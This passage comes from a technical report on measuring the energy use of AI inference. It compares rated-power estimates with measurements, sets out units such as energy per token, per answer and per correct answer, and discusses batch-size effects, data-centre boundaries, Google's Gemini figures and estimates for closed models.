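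The use-dependent part is harder to divide between jobs when power doesn't rise linearly with utilisation. With the curve that Fan and colleagues fitted, B adds 72 W if it starts on an idle server but 49 W if A is already running. An operator can avoid this problem by dividing the total in proportion to each job's use, whichever started first.

On a GPU, the "jobs" may be requests in the same batch. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate the energy per request by dividing the energy used while the batch is full by the number of tokens generated in that time, then multiplying by the average answer length in tokens. This gives a fair average across the requests, but it can't show that a request with a very long prompt used more energy than the others.

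### Testing rated power multiplied by time

The rated-power method does not account for utilisation. The estimate for a 700 W GPU that runs for two hours is 1.4 kWh, whatever its workload.

Chung and colleagues compared this estimate with measured GPU energy for 40 generative models on A100 and H100 GPUs. They ran the language models on widely used serving software and measured them while the servers were handling full batches. Estimates based on rated power were nearly always too high. The error was largest for CodeGemma 2B, a small model for writing code, on an H100, where the estimate was 4.1 times the measured energy. The GPU is rated at 700 W, so it drew only about 170 W on average.

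The size of the error depended on the type of model. The large language model Llama 3.1 70B drew far less than the maximum power on both GPUs, while the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came close to it. Llama spends most of its time in memory-bound decode, whereas Stable Diffusion is compute-bound, and moving data takes less power than calculating.

Power readings taken over time show the same difference. When Llama 3.1 8B ran on an H100, power spiked during an initial burst of prefill and then settled at a lower level, with regular dips while the CPU scheduled the next operations. With Stable Video Diffusion XT, which turns a still image into a short video, power reached the GPU's rated maximum 25 times per batch, once for each denoising step. However, diffusion models needed a reasonably large batch to come this close to the maximum.

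Rated power can therefore distort comparisons between models. If a language model draws half its GPU's rated power and an image model draws 95%, using rated power almost doubles the language model's apparent energy use relative to the image model's. It can also distort comparisons between GPUs. Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B ran at broadly similar speed and power on an A100 and an H100, so it used a comparable amount of energy on each. But the H100 is rated at 700 W and the A100 at 400 W, so using rated power would make the H100 look much less efficient for this model.

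### When rated power is close enough

The method's main advantage is that researchers can apply it to an old job whose power nobody recorded, as long as they know how long the job ran and on which GPUs. They can take the rated power from the GPU's data sheet. Under heavy load, a GPU keeps its power at or below its limit, so the result is a reasonable upper bound for the GPU itself. Some estimates calculate the runtime too, from FLOPs and the chip's peak speed, which assumes that the chip reaches that speed.

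The estimate can be very accurate for a fully loaded GPU. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) tested it on 42 language models and eight types of Nvidia GPU. The median error was 4.4% when the GPUs received many requests at once. When requests arrived at random intervals, as they would from users, the GPUs spent part of the time waiting and the median error was 190.1%, so the typical estimate was nearly three times the true figure.

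The 4.4% seems to conflict with the ML.ENERGY results, in which language models drew much less than rated power even with full batches. The choice of GPUs probably explains much of the difference. Fadel Argerich and colleagues included an H100 limited to 400 W instead of 700 W and several low-power cards, which reach their rated power more easily. One of these cards was the L4, rated at 72 W. When Enskat and Wiesner used an L4 for training, it drew 63 W even with a batch of one. Even so, very small models couldn't fully use the H100 and H200 that Fadel Argerich and colleagues tested, which fits the large error for CodeGemma 2B.

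Measurements of image models also support using rated power when batches are large enough. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured 1,200 image classifiers and found that each drew about the A100's rated power at its most efficient batch size. With small batches, the models drew less power but used more energy per image.

Multiplying rated power by a load factor improves the estimate, but the user has to choose the factor. Fadel Argerich and colleagues used 0.2 for a lightly loaded server and 0.6 for a busier one, which cut the median error from 190.1% to 26.0%. They chose the factors that best fitted their measurements, so a user guessing a factor would probably do worse. *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) assumed 26% of rated power and reported an average energy error of 15.3% in 46 tests with one request at a time.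 A full batch would draw much more than 26%, so this factor is unlikely to work for a busy chat service.

An estimate based on rated power can also come close to a metered one because its errors nearly cancel out. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* describes a test that repeated part of the training of Stable Diffusion on a server with eight A100s. The rated-power estimate for the whole training run was only 6% higher than the estimate from an external meter. The rated-power method overestimated the GPUs' power, since they drew well below their rating, but it left out the power used by the rest of the server.

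In *This Is Taking Too Long*, 90% of rated power multiplied by time was 16–43% below the measured energy for two Mistral models. But the measured energy for the smaller model on one A100 implies an average power of about 446 W, which is above the GPU's 400 W rating. A GPU shouldn't exceed its limit for a whole 40-minute run, so the software probably counted something besides the GPU. The result is therefore weak evidence that rated power underestimates a GPU's energy use.

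## Energy per token, per answer and per correct answer

Readings from a GPU's power sensor give the total energy the GPU used over a given time. To compare models, researchers divide that energy by the amount of work done, such as the number of tokens or answers produced. The same measurements can make a model look efficient in one unit and wasteful in another.

### Assigning a batch's energy to one answer

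With continuous batching, requests enter and leave the batch at different times, so no sensor reading belongs to one request alone. In the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, Chung and colleagues send the server a long list of prompts at once and average over the time when the batch is full, which they call the steady state:

energy per answer = (steady-state energy / steady-state tokens) × mean tokens per answer

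Energy per token here means energy per output token. If a hypothetical GPU uses 60 kJ in the steady state while generating 300,000 tokens, it uses 0.2 J per token, or 100 J for an average answer of 500 tokens. The 60 kJ includes the energy for reading the prompts, which this calculation spreads evenly over the output tokens.

The rule leaves out the start and end of the test. Near the end, only a few long answers are still running, so the batch is almost empty and each token takes much more energy. A busy service would fill the gaps with new requests, so including this period would overstate the service's energy per token.

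A server's average energy per output token can be a poor estimate for individual requests. In the H200 tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 16 requests at once, each request used about 74 J for a 10-token answer and 371 J for a 512-token answer. A server handling equal numbers of both would average 0.85 J per output token. Multiplying that average by length would give 8.5 J for a short answer, about a ninth of what it used, and 436 J for a long one. The mean energy per request, about 222 J, would still be correct.

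The rule also assigns the same energy to early and late tokens. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models generate up to 128,000 tokens per answer. Tokens in the last stretch of 8,000 used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first. By then the KV caches had grown so large that the server could run only 19–37% as many requests at once, while the GPU still drew 78–94% of its initial power. A flat rate per token would therefore assign too little energy to users with very long answers.

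### Longer answers and costlier tokens

Chung and colleagues applied the rule in their 2026 study, which covers 46 models in 1,858 combinations of model, task, hardware and settings. This is the study in which larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. It also shows how the task changes the energy of an answer. One of its models, Qwen 3 32B, can answer directly or reason at length first. The group ran it on a single B200, without reasoning for ordinary chat and with reasoning for graduate-level science questions:

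| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Mean tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 (J) | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 |

The reasoning answer uses 23 times as much energy as the chat answer, mostly because it is longer. At the chat rate of 0.151 J per token, its 7,035 tokens would use about 1,060 J, 11 times the energy of the chat answer.

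The rest comes from the higher energy per token, partly because long answers force the GPU to use a smaller batch. Running chat at a batch size of 128 raises its energy per token to 0.209 J, and at this rate the long answer would use about 1,470 J. Each step of the long answer also reads longer KV caches, which raises the energy per token to 0.312 J and the total to about 2,190 J. Multiplying the long answer's token count by chat's energy per token at its original, larger batch size would give less than half of that total.

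Images and videos in the prompt can raise the energy per token too. For three sizes of Qwen 3 model, prompts with images took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per output token as text-only prompts, and prompts with videos took 1.3 to 15 times as much. With the 8B model, the CPU needed so long to prepare the images that the GPU worked on small batches even though it had memory for larger ones.

### How much energy reasoning adds

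The factor of 23 reflects both reasoning and harder questions. The science questions would probably have led to longer answers than the chat prompts even without reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without it.

Yang and Armour did this as part of a larger study. They measured 86 released versions of open models on six machines, from a desktop with one gaming GPU to a server with eight H100s. Counting each reasoning mode separately, they had 134 configurations. Each configuration answered the questions in seven benchmarks, on subjects such as science, competition mathematics and coding, while the machine always had more requests waiting than it could process at once.

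Yang and Armour ran the same model on the same machine with its thinking mode on and off in 44 cases. Thinking multiplied GPU energy by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. Eight of the 44 scored lower with thinking on. The benefit depended mainly on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7.

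Some of these losses came from the limit on answer length, which was between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens depending on the benchmark. Thinking raised the average share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%, and answers cut off before their conclusion counted as wrong. The limit also reduced energy use, so the factor of 3.7 would probably be higher without it. When Yang and Armour let four thinking models write more than 32,000 tokens, the models gained between 6 and 25 points on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark but used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

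Other comparisons give very different factors. AI Energy Score, a public rating project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, tested models on 1,000 prompts in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that models used 30 times as much energy on average with reasoning as without. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), published a day earlier, put the factor at 100 for the same study. The project's own leaderboard contains even larger gaps. It lists the small model SmolLM3-3B at 18 Wh per 1,000 queries in one table and 12,791 Wh in another, apparently for reasoning.

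In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reasoning models used 1.7 to 14.3 times as much energy as non-reasoning models of similar size. The gap was smallest for the largest models, which spent a smaller share of their tokens on thinking. The comparisons were between different models, so they include differences unrelated to reasoning.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how long the answers are without reasoning. A few thousand tokens of reasoning multiply the energy of a one-line reply many times over, but add proportionally less when the model already writes out a page of working, as models often do with mathematics problems. The result from Yang and Armour best isolates the effect of thinking mode, but it applies to benchmark questions and can't be carried over to everyday chat.

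### Counting tokens or parameters instead

If longer answers use more energy, a customer might compare models' energy use by counting tokens. Yang and Armour tested this using the rank correlation between token counts and energy use, which is 1 when both give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.70–0.79. Token counts put 18–24% of pairs of configurations in the wrong order, whereas guessing would get about half of them wrong.

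Part of this success is easy to achieve, because thinking models write far more and use far more energy than non-thinking models. Within each group, differences in energy per token mattered about as much as differences in length. For example, the non-thinking models Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens on the same GPU, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

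Token counts are also a poor guide to which models are most efficient. Yang and Armour looked for configurations whose score no other configuration could match without using more energy, and found 25 across the three machines used for this test. When they repeated the search with tokens in place of energy, only 10 of the 25 remained. Searching by tokens favoured Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which gives short answers but uses roughly 3 J per token, and excluded models that generate many tokens but use little energy on each.

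Active parameter counts tracked energy less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.28–0.52, partly because a model's size is a poor predictor of how much text it generates.

Even energy per token doesn't reliably follow a model's total parameter count or the number of parameters active for each token. Chung and colleagues compared five Qwen 3 models on the science questions. The dense 32B model, which uses all its weights for every token, took 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. A larger mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters used more energy per token than the dense 32B model, because it needed extra GPUs to hold all 235 billion of its parameters.

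The size of a model's KV cache can also affect energy use more than its parameter count does. In the earlier ML.ENERGY tests, Chung and colleagues ran Microsoft's Phi-3 Small (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) on an A100. Mini's cache takes three times as much memory as Small's, so the GPU could process more of Small's requests at once. With large batches, Small therefore used less energy per answer than Mini.

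### Comparing models on different hardware

Yang and Armour ran the models in their middle size group, which need up to 96 GB of memory, on four machines. The same configuration used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy as on their reference machine, but the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Someone with one suitable GPU can therefore rank these models by efficiency on the other machines, but cannot predict how much energy they will use there.

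A model can use more energy per token if it doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. When Yang and Armour ran two models too large for a GH200's GPU memory and kept some of the weights in the slower CPU memory, each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy as they would have expected from models that fit.

The stable ranking also depends on keeping every machine fully loaded. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 and the newer B200 at equal reply speeds, choosing the most efficient batch size and number of GPUs for each. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35%. But the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more, and differences that large can easily change which of two models looks better. The B200 did worst when each token had to arrive within 50 ms, which required small batches.

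### Choosing the unit

The following example uses invented numbers for three models that answer the same questions:

| Model | Energy per token (J) | Tokens per answer | Energy per answer (J) | Share correct | Energy per correct answer (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 1,111 |
| B | 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 10% | 2,000 |
| C | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 80% | 750 |

Model A uses the least energy per token, but its answers are very long. Model B uses the least energy per answer, but most of its answers are wrong. Model C uses the most energy per token and the least per correct answer. The last column is the energy per answer divided by the share of answers that are correct, so it includes the energy spent on wrong answers.

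Energy per token is useful for engineers improving a server that runs one model. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because some give much longer answers than others to the same prompt. Chung and colleagues found that answers from Mistral Large were 36% longer on average than those from Mixtral 8×7B. For this reason, they mainly report energy per answer. Energy per answer is also the natural unit for estimating a service's total energy use, since people send requests and don't choose how many tokens the reply contains.

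Energy per correct answer suits tasks with answers that can be checked, such as mathematics or code that has to pass a test. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements on 165 assistant tasks that required software tools. Qwen3-30B on an Apple desktop used 3.28 kJ per task and completed 6.4% of the tasks correctly, which works out to about 51 kJ per correct answer. The larger MiniMax-M2.5 on eight H100s used 7.31 kJ per task but completed 16.4% correctly, or about 45 kJ per correct answer. Qwen therefore used less energy per task but more per correct answer, although the latter difference is within the margin of error because so few answers were correct. The result also depends on hardware, since Qwen used only about 12 kJ per correct answer on the same eight H100s.

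Energy per correct answer becomes unstable when a model is rarely right. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Yang and Armour found values from 0.54 to 815 Wh. Leaving out configurations with less than 5% accuracy reduced the maximum to 50 Wh. Even among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the problems, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh, though these configurations also differed in hardware.

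Energy per correct answer can also hide poor quality. A model that gets 40% of the questions right at 100 J per answer and one that gets 80% right at 200 J both use 250 J per correct answer, but few people would consider them interchangeable. Yang and Armour therefore report score and energy separately, and calculate how much energy a user could save by switching to a model that scores at least as well. In their main comparison, 61 of 82 configurations had an alternative that used less energy and scored at least as well. Those 61 used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as their lowest-energy alternative, depending on the size group. In the worst case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with thinking used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B without thinking, but scored lower (77.6 against 79.5).

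Scores and rankings also depend on how long answers are allowed to be. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models on AIME with a limit of 32,000 tokens and first with the highest limit. Energy per correct answer should therefore be reported together with the limit.

### Measuring one request at a time

An accurate energy measurement can still be misleading if the model is run in an unusual way. Critics make this objection to AI Energy Score, which runs every model with a batch size of 1. The project has each model answer 1,000 queries on H100s, repeats the test ten times, averages the GPU energy and awards one to five stars.

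A data centre would rarely choose to run a popular chat model this way. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google says the setting is probably unrepresentative of production and expects it to increase the energy per prompt. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates that figures which ignore batching and other common ways of speeding up a server overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. One of its examples is AI Energy Score's result of 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. The 4 to 20 range relies on a model of production servers, but direct tests give similar numbers.

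Yang and Armour ran seven configurations on eight H100s, first with full batches and then with one request at a time. With single requests, each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5, because the server generated tokens 11 times more slowly while its power fell only by a factor of 1.5. Using a single-request measurement for a busy server therefore overestimates its energy per token, and this error is larger than most of those from using rated power. For servers with full batches, the largest overestimate from rated power that Chung and colleagues found was 4.1 times. An estimate from rated power and the correct running time can therefore be closer to a busy server's energy use than a careful measurement at batch size 1.

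One argument for batch size 1 is fairness. The best batch size varies with the model, the GPU's memory and the reply speed users expect, so any other common setting would favour some models. AI Energy Score acknowledges that large services use bigger batches and says it fixed the size at 1 to make models comparable. Chung and colleagues criticise the choice but accept that such benchmarks serve a different purpose and aren't "fundamentally wrong".

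This defence works only if the ranking stays the same at larger batch sizes, and it sometimes doesn't. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, but their own test of three models on a B200 contradicts this. Converting their results to energy per correct answer gives:

| Model | Batch size 1 (kJ) | Batch size 64 (kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.9 | 1.24 |
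| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.9 | 0.76 |

GPT-OSS-120B goes from last place to first. Numerical precision can have a similar effect. Many models come in a version that stores its weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%, but less in 11 of 12 comparisons at batch sizes of 65 to 256. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit weights saved an average of 27% of the energy with full batches, with almost no change in score. A buyer who relied on tests with very small batches could choose the wrong version for a busy server.

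Local use is a better argument for testing at batch size 1. As Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out, that setting is realistic for a laptop or phone with one user, which usually handles one request at a time. They chose it to follow standard practice in tests of local use and to keep the effects of scheduling out of their comparisons. The argument supports their measurements on Apple computers more than it supports AI Energy Score, which runs its tests on data-centre GPUs that few people would use alone. AI Energy Score's ranking may still be a fair guide for home computers, since processing one request at a time is memory-bound on most hardware, but its figures in watt-hours are unlikely to apply to them.

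Tests with full batches can understate energy use, because fast replies may require smaller batches. In the ML.ENERGY tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Chung and colleagues found that allowing 77 ms per token, which is still faster than most people read, cut energy use by 44% compared with the fastest configuration.

Neither kind of test includes the time a server sits idle, because even at batch size 1 each request starts as soon as the last one ends. On a server with few users, the energy per answer could be higher than in either test once idle energy is included.

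## What is counted: chip, server or data centre

A study's measurement boundary is the set of equipment whose electricity it counts. Most published tests of energy per answer count only the GPUs. A chat service also needs CPUs and memory to run those GPUs, spare servers for busy periods, and a building that supplies power and cooling. For Google's Gemini assistant, counting all of this instead of only the working AI chips raises the measured energy of a typical answer by about 70%.

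### From the chip to the user's device

Each boundary contains the ones above it:

| Boundary | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | The GPU or other AI chip, with its own memory |
| Server | The host (CPUs and main memory), fans, drives and power supply losses |
| Service | Servers that stay on in reserve but have no requests |
| Data centre | Cooling and losses in the building's power equipment |
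| Full route to the user | Networks and the user's phone or computer |

The rest of the server can need almost as much power as the GPUs. Nvidia's server with eight H100s has a maximum power of 10.2 kW, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, but the GPUs' ratings add up to 5.6 kW. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* allows up to about 1,500 W for each 700 W GPU, including the rest of the server and the data centre.

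Operators report a data centre's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Google's data centres average 1.09, so cooling and power losses add 0.09 kWh to every kilowatt-hour that reaches a server. A server's fans and power supply count as computing equipment, as do idle servers. Multiplying a GPU's measured energy by PUE therefore adds the building's overhead for that GPU but leaves out the rest of the server and any idle servers.

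Studies usually exclude energy used outside the data centre. Google leaves out the internet and the user's device because it doesn't control them, and estimates that the network inside its data centres uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt. A laptop drawing 30 W uses 0.25 Wh in half a minute, about as much as Google's figure for the prompt itself. But the laptop would probably be on anyway, and its electricity isn't part of a data centre's demand.

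### How Google measured Gemini

In August 2025, Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which reports the energy used for text prompts in Gemini Apps. Google first listed every model that helps to run Gemini Apps, including those that classify, rank or route prompts. It used its records to find which machines ran each model and for how long, and measured the power of the accelerators and the host separately with meters on the power supplies.

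For each model, Google then added up the energy of all its machines, hour by hour:

E_total = sum of (P × t × PUE)

Here P is a machine's average power during the hour and t is how long the machine was assigned to the model, including idle time. Google calculated idle energy separately, as idle power multiplied by idle time, and split the remaining server energy between the accelerators and the host in proportion to their power. It then divided each part by the number of prompts over at least a day. This avoids dividing a batch's energy among its requests, but gives only an average for each model.

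For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Energy (Wh) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators while active | 0.14 | 58% |
| CPUs and memory while active | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

The total is 1.72 times the active accelerator energy, and the CPUs and memory account for most of the difference. Multiplying only the accelerator energy by Google's PUE would give 0.15 Wh, more than a third too low.

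According to Google's paper, AI Energy Score recommends correcting its GPU readings by adding 30% for the CPU and memory and assuming a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply the GPU energy by 1.56. Google's own figures give about the same multiplier when idle machines are excluded, but the CPU and memory account for more of it and data centre overhead for less.

The factor of 1.72 may not apply to other services. Google's PUE and idle energy are both unusually low, and the company attributes its low idle energy partly to moving models between machines as demand changes. Idle periods took a far larger share, nearly half, in the serving jobs that Lei and colleagues monitored. Google also measured the accelerators at their power supplies, which probably captures losses that a GPU's built-in sensor misses. A sensor reading would then need a larger correction.

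Google calculated a second figure, 0.10 Wh, to imitate a typical benchmark. Counting only the active accelerators lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. Using data only from the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, where the machines were busier, lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. The paper's headline comparison, a factor of 2.4, therefore combines a factor of 1.7 for the boundary with one of 1.4 for the choice of data centres.

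### What the median hides

To get the 0.24 Wh median, Google calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt that day. The figure is therefore not the median of individual prompts' energy use.

A service with three models shows the effect (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) |
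|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.2 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 |
| Large | 10% | 5.0 |

The small model serves the middle prompt, so the median is 0.2 Wh, while the mean is 0.77 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give only about a quarter of the service's energy use. If the large model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to 1.27 Wh and the median would stay the same.

Google chose the median because a small number of prompts, with very long answers or on underused machines, can dominate the mean and make it fluctuate over time. The median is a good choice for describing a typical user's prompt, but estimating the assistant's total electricity use requires the mean, because the total includes the energy-intensive prompts.

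Google also reports that the median energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of its machines. Under this method, the median can also fall when a lighter model starts to handle the median prompt, even if every model uses as much energy as before. The 33-fold drop may therefore not apply to people who use the largest models.

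The paper does not give the mean, the number of prompts, their typical length or the mix of models and chips, so outsiders can't use it to calculate Gemini's total energy or compare the 0.24 Wh fairly with a test on answers of known length. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that the paper also leaves out image and video generation. Google's emissions figure for a prompt is based on the same median.

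### Two other figures for a typical answer

OpenAI's chief executive gave a figure for ChatGPT two months before Google's paper, and researchers at Microsoft later modelled a typical answer from large open models. Both results are close to Google's:

| Service or models | Energy (Wh) | Statistic | Method | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Apps | 0.24 | Median | Measured | Data centre, with idle machines |
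| ChatGPT | 0.34 | "Average" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Open models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 | Median | Modelled | Data centre, without idle machines |

Sam Altman gives the ChatGPT figure of 0.34 Wh in a parenthesis in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post about the future of AI. He doesn't say what hardware it covers. If it covers only the GPUs, Google's factor of 1.72 would raise it to about 0.58 Wh, but if it covers the whole data centre, it needs no correction. He also doesn't explain what counts as a query, or whether the average includes long reasoning and image requests. The figure is a useful rough indication from someone with access to the data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it or compare it properly with Google's.

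Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft explain their method in full. Their study, which appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026, estimates the energy from a server's power and speed:

energy per answer = server power × PUE × output tokens / tokens per second

Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 7.14 kW, 70% of its maximum, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. If it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all the requests it is handling (an invented speed), a 300-token answer uses about 1,030 J, or 0.29 Wh.

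Oviedo and colleagues repeated this calculation 10,000 times for each model, varying the power, the PUE and the answer length, which had a median of 300 tokens. They took the speeds from Nvidia's tests of fully loaded H100 servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median result was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

Agreement with the figures for Gemini and ChatGPT only weakly supports the model, because many plausible values would fall within such a wide range. A comparison for a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, is more informative. The estimate was 0.39 Wh, while the ML.ENERGY group had measured 0.21 Wh of GPU energy for answers of similar length. The estimate is 1.9 times the measurement, and energy used by the rest of the server and the building could account for most of the difference.

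For long reasoning, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the estimated energy rose to 3.91 Wh. The true figure is probably higher. The calculation assumes the server keeps its speed on answers longer than 4,000 tokens, but late tokens in very long answers use more energy than early ones. The main calculation also fixes the prompt at 500 tokens, so it doesn't represent an agent that reads thousands of lines of code.

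In the same study, multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates a service's total. A billion queries at the median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 GWh, but Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 GWh. Their estimate includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Without it, the mean is about 0.56 Wh per query, still almost twice the median, because long answers raise it. If a tenth of the queries involved long reasoning, the total would be 1.7 GWh a day, and that tenth would use more than half of it.

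### How much benchmarks overstate energy use

The range of 4 to 20 times that Oviedo and colleagues give for figures that ignore batching comes from comparing their own estimates with three published ones, two of them from the International Energy Agency (IEA):

| Model | Source | Published figure (Wh) | Estimate by Oviedo and colleagues (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | IEA | 2.25 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
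| Llama 3.1 70B | AI Energy Score | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | IEA | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |

Only the figure for Llama is based on a measurement. Oviedo and colleagues divided AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh by 1.7 to estimate the energy used with 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights. The measurement covers only GPUs, while the 0.09 Wh figure includes the server and building, so the gap would be even larger if both covered the same parts of the data centre.

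Three comparisons are too few to establish a general range, but the single-request tests by Yang and Armour support the direction of the correction. The correction applies to services that keep their servers full. A company that runs its own model for a few dozen employees may use as much energy per answer as the benchmarks suggest.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting, uses the 4 to 20 range to argue that AI companies would benefit from publishing their own data, because outside estimates usually make their models look worse. This may be true for chat, but outside estimates can also be too low when they count only GPUs or assume short answers.

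### When the CPU does more of the work

In Google's breakdown for text prompts in a chat assistant, the CPUs and memory use about 43% as much energy as the accelerators. An AI agent also searches files, runs programs and tests code, usually on a CPU while the model waits for the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent generates text for a minute while the GPU draws 400 W and its host draws 100 W. The GPU uses 24 kJ of the combined 30 kJ, so its sensor captures 80% of the energy. The agent then spends a minute running tests, during which the host draws 300 W and the GPU, with its model still loaded, draws 120 W. Over the two minutes, the GPU uses 31.2 kJ of the combined 55.2 kJ, or 57%. On a busy server, the GPU would answer other people's requests during the second minute, so less of its energy would be attributed to the agent, and the host's share of the agent's total would be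 even larger.

If the tools run on another machine, a meter on the GPU server misses their energy too. Oviedo and colleagues leave tool calls out of their estimates and warn that these calls could account for most of the energy some agents use.

Using several agents also increases running time. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, tested six open models on five software engineering tasks, using setups that ranged from a single query to several cooperating agents. The multi-agent setups used 6.36 times as much energy as single queries on average and took 6.07 times as long. Single queries still had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks.

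Energy and time rose by nearly the same factor, which suggests that average power changed little and the extra energy came mostly from running longer. A host that draws steady power would also use about six times as much energy. Adding a fixed number of joules per task for the host would therefore understate the energy of long agent sessions. Multiplying host power by running time would give a better estimate.

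The CPU also has to decode and resize any images and videos in the prompt before the model can process them. If the CPU falls behind, as it did in one of the tests by Chung and colleagues, the GPU processes smaller batches. GPU readings include the extra energy this takes, but not the energy the CPU used to prepare the images.

### Estimating closed models from open ones

AI companies publish little data that customers can use to compare the energy use of commercial models. In late September 2026, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Google's figure covers a whole assistant, and Altman's covers an unspecified mix of ChatGPT queries.

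The research and advisory company Sustainable AI Group released a method called CLEER that month to fill the gap. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, also helped create AI Energy Score, but CLEER uses realistic batches instead of single requests. The name stands for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, and the method has four steps:

1. The group measures open models on known hardware, with different batch sizes and server settings. It has tested more than 20 models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs.
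2. It matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar.
3. It uses the power curves measured for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
4. It reports the result as a range.

Gemini's energy has to be estimated differently because it runs on Google's own chips, and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy directly. The group starts from Google's published accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, the chips' published power figures and assumptions about how Google runs them. Its Gemini estimates are therefore not an independent check on Google's paper.

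Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies the estimates to typical chat and coding-agent sessions. It includes the energy used by the accelerators, the host, idle capacity and the building. For the same task, estimated energy varied by a factor of more than 30 between models. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used over 100 times as much. Price was an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about a fifth of comparisons.

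The matching step is the weakest part of the method. If it relies on speed, a large model on a lightly loaded server can look the same as a smaller model in a full batch, even though their energy per token may be very different. Testing many configurations helps establish how wide the range should be, but only data from the company can show which configuration it uses. Sustainable AI Group calls the results estimates and says it will replace them when companies publish trustworthy measurements.

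The dashboard also gives every model the same number of tokens. This isolates differences in energy per token but leaves out the extra energy a model uses if it writes longer answers. To include it, a customer can multiply CLEER's energy per token by the token counts on their bill.

The totals also depend on PUE, which the dashboard sets to 1.45 by default, as an average for US data centres. For the same server energy, this gives a total a third higher than Google's PUE of 1.09 would. Users should change the setting before comparing a CLEER estimate with a company's own figure.

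## Estimating a language model's energy from its operation count

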